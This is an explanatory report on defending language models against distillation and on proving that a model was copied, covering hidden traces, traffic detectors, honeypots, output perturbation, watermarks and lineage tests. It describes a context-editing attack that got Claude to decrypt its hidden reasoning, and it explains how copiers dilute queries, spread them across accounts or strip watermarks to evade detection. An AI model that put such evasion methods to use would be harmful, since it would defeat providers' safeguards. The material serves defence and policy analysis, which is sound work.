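A provider can try to protect its model by limiting what customers receive, monitoring their requests for signs of copying, or altering its answers so that a surrogate learns less from them. All three measures also affect honest customers, who use the same API and often ask similar questions.

### Keeping the reasoning hidden

Besides limiting the scores they return, OpenAI and Anthropic withhold their models' full reasoning traces. Withholding traces makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. In the Trace Inversion experiment with R1, for example, a surrogate trained on rebuilt traces improved about half as much as one trained on the real traces.

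Hidden reasoning traces can also leak. Claude's API returns them in encrypted "thinking blocks", and the customer's program sends the blocks back with each new message so that Claude can use its earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, someone who edited the part of the conversation that came before a block could get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they differ. This check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, including Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic began with new accounts because distillation was most concentrated among them.

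Some Claude models can read a block only when the request comes from the account that created it or a linked account, such as one in the same organisation. If Anthropic bans a copier's account, the copier therefore can't simply continue its saved conversations from a new account. Anthropic also restricts the transfer of reasoning from its more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards.

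The rule also burdens honest developers. Many edit earlier messages for ordinary reasons, such as to replace a long conversation with a summary or to add a tool halfway through. They now have to adapt their programs or let the API drop the affected blocks. If it drops them, Claude continues without its earlier reasoning and may produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Anthropic has added features that let developers make both kinds of edit without breaking the rule.

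A provider could also remove the visible working from its answers. Jiang (2026) tested this in *DistillGuard* by training a 7-billion-weight Qwen surrogate on a 14-billion-weight Qwen target's answers to 10,000 prompts. The surrogate scored 67.8 per cent on MATH500 when the answers included the working and 31.4 per cent when they did not. Its score on a programming test did not fall, probably because code itself shows how to solve the problem.

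The target's mathematics score fell from 78.4 to 12.6 per cent when Jiang graded the shortened responses. Deleting the working after a model has finished should not change its final answer, so the deletion probably removed or garbled many final answers. If so, the surrogate was trained on damaged responses, and the experiment exaggerates both how well hiding a separate reasoning trace protects the target and how much it lowers the target's score.

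### Checking who the customer is

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends stronger identity checks, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. These checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts under fake names. They are less effective against a reseller with real customers, because the provider learns who opened the account but not who sent each request. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company, which might have passed a check on whether the business existed. Honest customers would also have to provide more personal information, which some could not or would not do.

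### Comparing queries with normal traffic

The purpose of a single request is rarely clear, so detectors look for patterns across many requests. Researchers developed two well-known detectors, PRADA and SEAT, for image classifiers. PRADA measures the distance from each query to the most similar earlier one and checks whether these distances follow the bell curve expected from ordinary use. SEAT looks for pairs of unusually similar queries, which can occur when someone copying a model sends many variations of one picture.

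In their original forms, neither PRADA nor SEAT works well on text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, found that both did about as well as random guessing. PRADA flagged 49.0 per cent of copiers' query streams and 51.6 per cent of normal users', while SEAT flagged 15.0 and 14.3 per cent respectively.

Their own detector compares whole batches of queries through a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It converts each query into an embedding and calculates a similarity, $k$, between every pair. For a batch of normal queries $R$ and an incoming batch $T$, the score is

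$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(r,r')} + \overline{k(t,t')} - 2\,\overline{k(r,t)}$$

where the bars mean averages over pairs of different queries. The first two terms measure how similar the queries are within each batch, and the third measures how similar they are across the two. If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, the terms roughly cancel.

Suppose two queries have a similarity of 1 if they concern the same subject and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that normal traffic is 50 per cent programming, 30 per cent writing and 20 per cent medicine. Two normal queries then match 38 per cent of the time ($0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2$). In a large batch of only medical questions, every pair matches, and each question matches a normal query 20 per cent of the time. The score is $0.38 + 1 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.98$.

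If the medical questions make up 5 per cent of an otherwise normal batch, the score falls to about 0.002. The score is proportional to the square of the copier's share of the traffic, so at one twentieth it is a four-hundredth of what it would be if the whole batch came from the copier. Random differences between normal batches can easily hide a score this small.

To set the alarm threshold, the team compared 1,000 pairs of normal batches and chose a level that 95 per cent of the scores did not exceed. A provider can do this without any examples of copying. These are the averages for 14 combinations of normal and extraction queries, in batches of 1,500:

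| Extraction queries in the batch | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The detector works much better on large batches. On five of the combinations, when extraction queries made up 5 per cent of each batch, it caught 74.4 per cent of batches of 1,500 queries but only 1.2 per cent of batches of 100. To catch diluted copying, a provider therefore has to wait for more traffic or combine the traffic of many accounts.

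Some of these tests were easier than monitoring a general chatbot because the normal traffic came from narrow tasks, such as classifying film reviews, while the extraction queries were derived from Wikipedia. A general chatbot receives both kinds of text and many others, so a copier's queries would stand out less.

The detector also needs a record of normal traffic that is free of copiers' queries. When 5 per cent of the queries in that record came from copiers, the detector raised false alarms on 62.7 per cent of normal batches. Copiers have allegedly queried some companies' models since 2024. This could be a serious problem for those companies, because their traffic records may already contain many such queries.

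### Queries from real people

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues tested MMD, SEAT and PRADA on groups of 50 queries. The results for QEDKS, which generates its questions, and SeqKD, which mostly reuses real people's questions, show how much the source matters:

| Detector | QEDKS groups detected | SeqKD groups detected | False alarms on normal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 100% | 0% | 0 of 4 |
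| SEAT | 100% | 5% | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 0% | 5% | 1 of 4 |

MMD and SEAT caught every group of generated questions and almost none of the natural ones. Neither raised a false alarm, but this is weak evidence because the test included only four normal groups. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all normal groups would still have a 6 per cent chance of flagging none of the four.

The weakness on natural questions matters because Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of forwarding their own customers' requests to Claude. A detector based only on wording would be unlikely to flag those requests.

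### Linking accounts

Providers can also look at how and when requests arrive. According to Help Net Security, the advisory's warning signs include round-the-clock use without normal pauses, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and coordinated behaviour across accounts. Anthropic links accounts by similarities in wording, payment methods and timing, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

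Several of these signs can have innocent explanations, such as automated work that runs overnight. Anthropic reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, but many honest customers also switch quickly. The evidence is stronger when hundreds of accounts share a payment method, send similar requests and switch models together.

Public information can also help, as when Anthropic matched staff profiles to Moonshot's requests, but a careful operator would leave fewer traces. The advisory also recommends that developers, cloud companies and API platforms share suspicious addresses and timing patterns, since each may see only part of a campaign.

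### How many flags are right

A low false-positive rate does not guarantee that most flagged requests are extraction attempts. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests a day. Its classifier catches 90 per cent of extraction requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of honest ones. If a fraction $\pi$ of all requests are extraction, the fraction of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.001\,(1-\pi)}$$

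| Share of traffic that is extraction | Extraction requests caught | Honest requests flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |

In all three rows, the classifier is equally accurate and wrongly flags about 10,000 honest requests a day. When extraction is rare, those mistakes greatly outnumber the extraction requests it catches.

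A provider can reduce the harm by waiting for several flags before it acts against an account. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, the average account sent 26 requests a day. If all 26 were extraction requests, this classifier would flag about 23 of them. An honest customer who sent as many requests would get a false flag about once every 38 days.

That calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are spread evenly across customers, which is unlikely. A teacher who asks for detailed worked solutions, or a researcher who studies how models reason, might trigger the classifier every day. Counting flags would then make these honest customers look more suspicious.

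### Anthropic's figures of October 2026

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted from Claude was now "10 to 100 times lower" than before. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* also reports Anthropic's claim that its safety system has a false-positive rate of less than 0.1 per cent. No independent auditor has confirmed either figure.

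Anthropic controlled how reasoning moved between accounts, used a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and banned or limited persistent offenders, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Internal and external teams tried to get past the classifiers, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. It banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began.

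The reduction applies only to reasoning tokens, but ordinary answers can also train a surrogate. Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the measured total would also fall if a copier switched to a method the company had not noticed and kept collecting traces. KultureGeek points out that the figures do not show whether copiers have moved to other providers.

Even a large reduction may leave enough material for some kinds of training. A tenfold cut to Zhipu's trace collection in June would have left about 77,000 exchanges. A hundredfold cut would have left about 7,700, which is still more than the 1,000 traces Muennighoff and colleagues used for s1.

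Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its safeguards block, even when Claude produces no answer, in order to make repeated extraction attempts expensive. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* notes that honest customers may also have to pay for requests that the filters block by mistake.

Anthropic says it has also given up revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. At the input and output prices assumed earlier, each trillion would bring in $5 million to $20 million. The company acknowledges it does not know how long its defences will hold against new methods.

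### Answers that teach a surrogate less

Instead of blocking a request, a provider can try to write an answer that is useful to a reader but poor training material. Antidistillation sampling, or ADS, does this one token at a time. It uses a small substitute model to estimate how much each possible next token would harm a surrogate that trained on it. If $p_k$ is the target's original probability for token $k$, $\Delta_k$ is the estimated harm and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence, a simplified version of the new probability is

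$$\tilde p_k = \frac{p_k\, e^{\lambda \Delta_k}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{\lambda \Delta_j}}$$

Suppose the target is solving an equation and could correctly continue with "factor" or "expand", with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If $\lambda\Delta$ is 0 for "factor" and 1 for "expand", the new probabilities are 0.36 and 0.64. The target will now usually choose "expand", which may still lead to the right answer but gives a surrogate a less helpful example. A larger $\lambda$ would harm surrogates more, but would also make the target's answers worse by raising the probability of words that were originally unlikely.

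DOGe retrains the target's last layer so that its answers stay accurate but are harder for a student model to learn from. The provider does this once, in advance, so every customer of that version receives the altered answers. Trace Rewriting leaves the target unchanged and uses a language model to rewrite each complete answer, following instructions optimised to make the result less useful for training.

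Liu and colleagues tested all three on surrogates trained with 1,000 queries. These are the changes in average accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on unaltered answers:

| Copying method | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| QEDKS | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| SODA | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

ADS had a noticeable effect on QEDKS but little on the other methods, and two of the nine surrogates did slightly better with altered answers. Differences of less than a point could easily be due to chance. But small losses may still matter, because these surrogates probably owed much of their accuracy to their starting model. If the target's answers had added only two points, losing one would halve the benefit of copying.

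Jiang tested simpler alterations. The table shows scores in per cent on MATH500 and HumanEval+, an extended version of the programming test HumanEval. The target's scores after each defence are calculated from the relative losses in the paper:

| Defence | Surrogate, mathematics | Surrogate, programming | Target, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 |
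| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 |

Paraphrasing did not help, presumably because a model can learn the same method from a reworded solution. Deliberate errors harmed customers far more than the copier. They lowered the target's mathematics score by 18 points and the surrogate's by about one, though the surrogate's conversation rating also fell, from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. The experiment used only one pair of models, both from the Qwen family, and the results could differ for other pairs.

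The copier in that experiment used every answer as it came. Someone who checked answers first could discard many of the false ones.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) treats copying as a contest in which the provider chooses how to alter its answers and the copier responds by changing how the student model learns from them. In tests on two sets of mathematics problems, students that adapted in this way were about 1.5 times as accurate as passive ones against the best existing defences.

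Strong defences also take more computing time. The paper proposes a faster method that avoids text to which the target assigns a much higher probability than a student would, because a student would learn most from such text. On school mathematics problems, this method took about 1.6 times as long as normal generation, compared with 2.9 times for the leading alternative. Against adaptive students, the slower defence lost much of its advantage. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that defences are also weak when reinforcement learning follows distillation.

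### Leading a copier towards useless facts

A knowledge honeypot is designed to waste the copier's query budget. *Let Them Steal* describes a collection of 1,500 accurate but unhelpful topics for each subject, such as obsolete medical theories. The answer for each topic mentions three others in the collection. When a series of questions looks like extraction, the system adds a sentence about one of these topics to its normal answer. A copying program that follows up unfamiliar terms will query that topic, find three more, and keep exploring the decoys.

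The experiment used GPT-4.1 as the target and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the surrogate, with 500 queries. On a set of medical exam questions, the honeypot reduced the surrogate's agreement with the target from 62.3 to 54.1 per cent. Across five tests in medicine, finance and law, the average reduction was 6.2 points.

The honeypot depends on the copier basing new questions on earlier answers, and it had almost no effect on copiers with a fixed list of questions. Splitting the queries among 20 sessions reduced its effect on medical questions to about one point, because the system had to identify the copier again in each one. The campaigns that Anthropic reported spread their requests over thousands of accounts, so a honeypot that judged each session separately might have done little against them.

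The detector flagged none of 8,242 ordinary test questions. This is encouraging, but the result may not hold over months of customer traffic, which is more varied than exam questions. A customer flagged by mistake would still receive a correct answer, followed by an irrelevant fact.

### Changing answers without telling the customer

The advisory goes further than any of these experiments. According to Help Net Security, it says providers can send suspected distillers to less capable models without notifying them. Providers can also vary their responses, limit the depth of reasoning, or make the style inconsistent. Once a provider confirms that an operator is distilling its model, it can secretly alter the answers.

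Secretly altering answers has a practical advantage over returning an error. Copiers who receive an error know that the provider has detected them, and they can find out which requests get through by trying repeatedly. If they don't know that the answers have been altered, they may spend weeks collecting bad training data.

For honest customers, secret changes are worse than a refusal. A company whose request is refused can complain, try another provider or ask a person, but one that is secretly switched to a weaker model may rely on a bad answer about a contract or a medicine without knowing that anything is wrong. In the example where extraction makes up 0.01 per cent of traffic, acting on every flag would secretly worsen the answers to about 10,000 honest requests and 900 extraction requests a day.

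Researchers are at particular risk of being mistaken for distillers, because both often send large, systematic sets of questions. If a provider secretly gives a weaker model to a team testing whether a model can help design a weapon, the team might wrongly report that the stronger model is safe. The advisory says providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when models change, but a provider may not recognise an academic who uses an ordinary account.

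In June 2026 Anthropic announced hidden safeguards that would make Claude Fable 5 less helpful for developing competing models, but said that its measures against distillation would remain visible. It estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced such hidden interventions.

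The case for secrecy also depends on how much the changes harm copiers. Varying style, as the advisory suggests, resembles the paraphrasing that had no effect in Jiang's experiment, where deliberate errors mainly harmed the target's own users. Secretly switching a confirmed distiller to a weaker model is easier to justify, since few honest customers would suffer and the surrogate could acquire only the weaker model's capabilities. For accounts that are only suspected, the evidence supports a visible restriction and a way to appeal.

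The agencies also suggest applying differential privacy to a model's outputs, but this protects individual records rather than the general patterns a copier usually wants. Jiang argues that protecting generated text this way would require an impractical amount of noise.

### Conversations bought from someone else

Most of these defences do little against a company that buys records of other people's conversations, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. The buyer never sends a request, so the provider has no account to check or ban. The questions come from people with ordinary purposes, so detectors that look for artificial questions will mostly miss them.

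Altering answers doesn't solve this problem either. If a provider alters only the answers it sends to suspected distillers, the conversations that ordinary users sell or that are sold without their knowledge will still contain normal answers. To spoil those conversations as training data, the provider would have to alter everyone's answers, including those sent to customers who have done nothing wrong.

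The provider can still act against the reseller that logs the conversations if it can tell that reseller's accounts from others. Hiding the reasoning also helps, because the reseller's records contain only what the user or the user's program received. Encrypted thinking blocks would be little use to a buyer if Claude could read them only for the original account. But a buyer can still train a surrogate on the visible answers, and the provider may see no sign of this until the finished model appears.

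## Showing that a model was trained on another's output

A provider that suspects copying usually has only the rival's finished model to examine, often through an API. That model's answers may resemble those of the provider's model for innocent reasons. Both developers may have trained on the same web pages, which now include many chatbot answers that users have posted. Correct answers also tend to look alike. If two unrelated models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, they will still agree on about 65 per cent of the questions. Real models probably agree more often, because models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes.

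An owner therefore needs evidence that would be very unlikely without copying. The owner can plant a pattern in its model's answers in advance, or look for traces that training on the answers leaves even without a planted pattern.

### A pattern set by a secret key

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider places in a model's outputs and can later test for. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the kind that much of the later research builds on. Before the target writes each token, a program combines a secret key with the few preceding tokens. It uses the result to pick a random-looking set of favoured tokens, which makes up a fraction $g$ of the vocabulary, and adds a fixed amount to their logits. This makes the target more likely to choose favoured tokens, but the set changes with the preceding words, so the text looks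 ordinary to a reader without the key.

For example, a model might be equally likely to call the weather "cold" or "chilly". If the program favours "chilly" and adds 2 to its logit, the word's probability rises from 50 to 88 per cent. The watermark has less effect when the model has little choice. If one token has a probability of 99.9 per cent, adding 2 to the logit of the only alternative raises that alternative's probability from 0.1 to just 0.7 per cent. Code and arithmetic, which copiers often want, leave the model less choice than ordinary prose and so carry a weaker watermark.

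To test a text of $T$ tokens, the owner uses the key to work out which tokens were favoured at each position and counts how many, $k$, the text contains. Text without the watermark should contain about $gT$. The test measures how far the count is above that number, in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{k - gT}{\sqrt{T g (1-g)}}$$

Suppose $g$ is 0.5 and 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are favoured. The expected number is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50, so $z$ is 4. Chance alone would produce a score this high about once in 30,000 tests. That probability is the p-value, and a smaller p-value is stronger evidence. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses a $z$ of 4 as its threshold for detecting a watermark.

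A surrogate trained on watermarked answers learns some of the same preferences, but more weakly. If it chose favoured tokens 52 per cent of the time, the owner could not detect this from a single short answer, since 52 favoured tokens out of 100 give a $z$ of only 0.4. At 50.5 per cent, the owner would need 160,000 tokens to reach a $z$ of 4.

### How much of the mark a copy inherits

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, measured this inheritance. They had a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens in all. They then trained an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked examples. The table shows how much of the training data had to carry the watermark for the test to give a p-value below 1 in 100,000:

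| What the owner knows | Suspect model has public weights | Suspect model returns only text |
|---|---|---|
| Which answers the copier received | 1% | 1% |
| Nothing about the copier's data | 5% | about 10% |

A provider that has traced a campaign to particular accounts could use its records of the answers those accounts received. If the copier bought conversations from someone else, the provider would have to rely on the harder version of the test. Testing a model that returns only text took roughly 10,000 queries, so the provider would have to query its rival's service heavily.

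The test can easily give a false positive. Its formula treats every token as a separate piece of evidence, but the owner prompts the suspect model with watermarked text to draw out the pattern, and the model may repeat phrases from the prompt. When Sander and colleagues counted those repeats, models that had never trained on watermarked data gave an average p-value below $10^{-30}$, which would have looked like overwhelming proof of copying. After the team excluded the repeats, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected without such training.

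Inheritance also depends on how many preceding tokens the program combines with the key. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, trained a 7-billion-weight Llama model on 200,000 watermarked questions and answers from a Chinese model, GLM-4-9B. They also tested SynthID-Text, a watermark that Google DeepMind has built into its Gemini chatbots. Instead of changing logits, SynthID-Text holds a knockout tournament between candidate tokens, with rules set by the key. These are the median p-values for blocks of a million tokens:

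| Preceding tokens used | Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰ |
| 1 | below 10⁻²⁵⁰⁰ | below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

When a watermark uses the three preceding tokens to choose which tokens to favour, there are so many possible combinations that each one rarely appears often enough in the surrogate's training data for the surrogate to learn the favoured tokens. A watermark can therefore identify a chatbot's own text very well and still leave no trace in a surrogate trained on that text. If the watermark uses fewer preceding tokens, the surrogate inherits it more strongly, but the pattern is simpler and easier for outsiders to work out.

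Even a valid positive result shows only that the suspect model's training data contained watermarked text, not who collected the text or how. As Sander and colleagues point out, freelancers paid to write training examples sometimes use a chatbot to write them, so a developer could acquire watermarked text without knowing it.

### When the mark disappears

A negative result is only weak evidence that a model was not trained on another's output. Pan and colleagues tested several ways of removing an inherited watermark. The most effective raised the p-values above 0.01, too high to support an accusation. In the experiments with the 7-billion-weight Llama, this method never lowered the surrogate's score by more than 5 per cent on any of three benchmarks, and in about half the cases the score rose. They tested only one target and two small surrogates, but the results suggest that a determined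 copier could hide the evidence and still keep the benefit of copying.

Watermarks can also fade when no one tries to remove them. When Sander and colleagues trained a surrogate further on human-written text, the p-value rose from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) also reports that models lose a learned watermark when they train on normal text. Most commercial models go through several rounds of training, so a watermark learned early may be faint by release.

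Watermarks from different targets can also interfere with each other. Pan and colleagues trained a surrogate on equal numbers of answers from two targets, each with a different type of watermark. The p-value rose from about $10^{-28}$ to $10^{-8}$ for Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermark, and from $10^{-10}$ to 0.003 for SynthID-Text. Some of this increase must come from halving the number of answers from each target. Still, the interference could matter in practice, because the American agencies allege that several Chinese companies used models from more than one provider.

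Some watermarks are designed specifically for reasoning traces. ReasMark (2026), for example, aims to keep reasoning attributable after distillation. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), which introduced the Trace Rewriting defence described in the previous section, reports that the technique can also embed a watermark that its developers detected "with essentially no false alarms" in their own tests. A provider that hides its traces would benefit from these watermarks only if copiers obtained the traces anyway, as some have allegedly done with Claude's.

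### Watermarks in the common benchmark

Liu and colleagues included three watermarking methods in their benchmark of copying methods and defences, using a Qwen target and 1,000 answers for each surrogate. For every surrogate trained on watermarked answers, they trained another in the same way on unmarked ones. These are the p-values for the method from Sander and colleagues:

| Copying method | Trained on unmarked answers | Trained on watermarked answers |
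|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| SODA | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

None of the three pairs shows an inherited watermark, and the SODA result moved in the wrong direction. The QEDKS result is more worrying because the surrogate trained on watermarked answers had a p-value of 1 in 39 million, which would look conclusive in a legal complaint, but the surrogate trained on unmarked answers had nearly the same p-value, 1 in 38 million. Repeated phrases, which misled Sander and colleagues' early tests, may be the cause. Comparing the two surrogates revealed the error, but a company accusing a rival would have no version of the rival's model trained on unmarked answers to compare.

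The other two methods did no better. The strongest result for ADFP, a method designed to leave a fingerprint in distilled models, corresponds to a p-value of 0.88. GINSEW hides a regular wave in the target's token choices and looks for the same frequency in the surrogate's choices. Its scores were practically zero for every surrogate.

The benchmark's conditions were difficult for a watermark. Liu and colleagues used four preceding tokens and 1,000 answers, whereas Sander and colleagues' main experiment used two preceding tokens and 100,000 examples. The benchmark therefore does not contradict the earlier success. It suggests that a provider can't expect a watermark to reveal small campaigns and would have to design it from the start so that models trained on the provider's output inherit it.

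Liu and colleagues also tested whether rewriting watermarked answers before training would hide the evidence. For Sander and colleagues' method, the p-value rose from 0.31 to 0.53 with one type of rewriting and to 0.80 with another. The watermark was too weak to detect before rewriting, so this does not show that rewriting would hide a detectable one. Rewriting made the copy worse, reducing its average accuracy from 58.1 per cent to 56.1 and 48.6 per cent respectively, and its similarity to the target's responses from 0.377 to 0.173 and 0.088. Pan and colleagues also found that rewriting the training text generally made copies worse, but their most effective way of removing the watermark did not involve rewriting.

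### Lineage tests that need no mark

A lineage test looks for signs that one model derives from another, and it can work even if the provider never watermarked anything. DuFFin, the lineage test in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, asks both models the same multiple-choice questions and measures how often they choose the same option. The team used 508 questions, three surrogates trained on the target's answers and four control models that were not:

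| Model | Relation to the target, Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | Same option as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Control from the same family | 70.5% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | Control from an older Qwen family | 54.7% |
| QEDKS surrogate | Copy | 46.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Control from another developer | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Control and starting model for the copies | 27.8% |
| SODA surrogate | Copy | 25.4% |
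| SeqKD surrogate | Copy | 25.2% |

The AUC was 0.167, much worse than guessing, because most of the controls scored higher than the copies. Seven models are too few to estimate the test's accuracy, but the table shows why agreement with the target can mislead. The two highest scores belong to models that Alibaba developed itself, probably with much of the same training data as the target. Two of the copies agreed with the target slightly less than their starting model did.

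The copies had trained on only 1,000 answers, though, and may not have learned much from them. QEDKS produced both the most accurate copy in this part of the benchmark and the one with the highest lineage score. A lineage test might work better on a copy trained on millions of answers, which is also the most commercially important case.

*Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, presented at ICLR 2026, describes a more detailed comparison. It calculates the probability of each sentence a distilled model writes under three models: the teacher, the original student before distillation, and the distilled student. If the sentence has a high probability under the teacher and the distilled student but not under the original student, the distilled student probably learned it from the teacher. The method was designed to study distillation and would be hard to use in a dispute, because the accuser would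 have to know which model the rival started from and obtain probabilities from all three models, which many commercial APIs withhold.

### Tests for a copied dataset

The medical publisher from the earlier example suspects that a rival trained an AI tutor on its 50,000 exam questions. Membership inference on any one question would be weak evidence, so the publisher can combine results from many questions, which is called dataset inference.

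The publisher calculates how probable the rival's model finds each published question, and does the same for comparable questions that it never released. Let $d$ be the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and $n$ the number of questions in each group. Then, approximately,

$$z = d\sqrt{n/2}$$

If the difference is 0.05 standard deviations, 1,000 questions in each group give a $z$ of only 1.1, which could easily arise by chance. Reaching a $z$ of 4 takes 12,800 questions in each group. The publisher would have to write and hold back many questions that it could otherwise sell.

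The comparison can also be unfair if the unreleased questions are newer, because they may mention drugs that were less common when the rival collected its data. The rival's model would then give them lower probabilities even if it had never seen the publisher's database. The best protection is to choose the unreleased questions at random when each batch is written.

Checking for a planted false entry takes fewer questions. Mapmakers have long drawn invented streets so that they can recognise copies of their maps. The publisher could cite a nonexistent study by an author with an unusual invented name. If the rival's tutor mentioned the study, coincidence would be unlikely. An invented fact can also survive rewriting, since a model that rewords a question may keep its references. But honest students would see the false reference too, and inventing a drug interaction would be dangerous.

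A copyright trap is a distinctive sentence that an owner inserts into a text, usually many times, so that a model will memorise it. The publisher might write 1,000 similar sentences, draw one at random and publish only that one. A model that never saw the database has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the published sentence the highest probability. The chance that it would do so for two separate traps is one in a million. Because the sentence is drawn at random, the result can't be explained by both companies having learned from the same web pages, unless another website had copied the publisher's page with the trap in it.

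Traps can also fail. Deduplication may remove the repetitions, and rewriting replaces the planted wording. A rival that trained on synthetic questions might never reproduce the trap, because very unusual text tends to leave little trace in synthetic data.

### Evidence against the innocent

An accuser can produce impressive statistics by choosing the test after seeing the suspect model. Suppose a provider tries 100,000 different keys on an innocent model's text. About three will give a $z$ above 4 by chance, and the provider could present one of those keys as its secret key. It could also search thousands of questions for the hundred on which the two models agree most, and call those its lineage test. *False Claims Against Model Ownership Resolution* (USENIX Security, 2024) examines how a dishonest accuser can manufacture such evidence against an independent model.

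An owner can guard against this suspicion by depositing its key and test questions with a third party before the rival's model comes out. It can also store a cryptographic fingerprint of them, which doesn't reveal them but can later be used to prove that they haven't changed. For a watermark, the owner would need dated examples of its own marked outputs.

Outsiders can also create false evidence by forging a watermark. An and colleagues built a system that imitates another model's watermark in the text it writes, without knowing the key. Their target was a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and they set the detector to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts. On creative writing, the detector accepted 93 per cent of the forgeries and 82 per cent of the genuine texts. On book reports, it accepted 70 per cent of the forgeries and 75 per cent of the genuine texts.

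Forgery did not always work. When An and colleagues imitated the SynthID-Text watermark on book reports, the detector accepted only 13 per cent of the forgeries. It also flagged 9 per cent of the forging model's unmarked texts, instead of the intended 1 per cent, so a detector's false-alarm rate can change with the type of text.

Someone could forge a watermark to make a harmful text appear to come from a reputable provider. In principle, someone could also post large amounts of text with a forged watermark online, and a developer that collected it would seem to have distilled a model it never used. No such case appears to be publicly known, but because it is possible, a watermark alone cannot establish where training data came from.

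### A model that gives another model's name

Users sometimes notice that a chatbot calls itself ChatGPT or Claude although another company made it. Zhao and colleagues write that studies have reported similarities between some models and leading commercial ones, including in "identity characteristics", but that specific claims of copying are contested.

A model calling itself ChatGPT is weak evidence that it was trained on ChatGPT's output, because the web contains many examples of chatbots introducing themselves. A language model trained on thousands of copies of "I am ChatGPT, a language model trained by OpenAI" may continue the words "I am" in the same way, even if its developer never queried ChatGPT. Suppose that 60 per cent of models distilled from ChatGPT make this slip and 30 per cent of other models do. Someone who began with even odds that a model was distilled from ChatGPT should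 raise them only to two to one after seeing the slip. These percentages are invented, and without real ones nobody can say how strong the evidence is.

The lack of a slip is even weaker evidence against copying, since a copier can easily delete the target's name from the training data. A slip can also result from forwarding rather than training. If a company forwards its customers' requests to Claude, as Moonshot allegedly did, an answer that names Claude is accurate.

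### What a court or regulator could ask for

A p-value is the chance of a result if the test's assumptions hold, not the chance that the accused company is innocent. The false alarm with a p-value of 1 in 38 million shows that a faulty assumption can be much more dangerous than bad luck, so a court should care more about how often the whole procedure has wrongly flagged a model.

An expert can estimate a test's false-alarm rate by running the test on control models that could not have learned from the target, such as models released before it. The controls should also include models as similar to the suspect as possible, because DuFFin's scores were highest for models from the target's own family. With only four controls and no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 53 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If there are still no false alarms, that upper limit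 falls to about 3 per cent with 100 controls and about 1 per cent with 300.

A court could reasonably expect the accuser to fix its key, questions and threshold in advance, disclose every test it ran, and let an independent expert repeat the test. An accuser that tested 1,000 models with a $z$ threshold of 4 would have a 3 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, even if all the test's assumptions held. It should either raise the threshold or confirm any positive result with fresh questions.

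A regulator deciding whether to open an inquiry could accept weaker evidence, since the inquiry would be meant to find better evidence. A suspicious lineage score, together with account records linking the company to large numbers of queries, might justify asking for documents, but the score alone would be a poor reason to impose a penalty.

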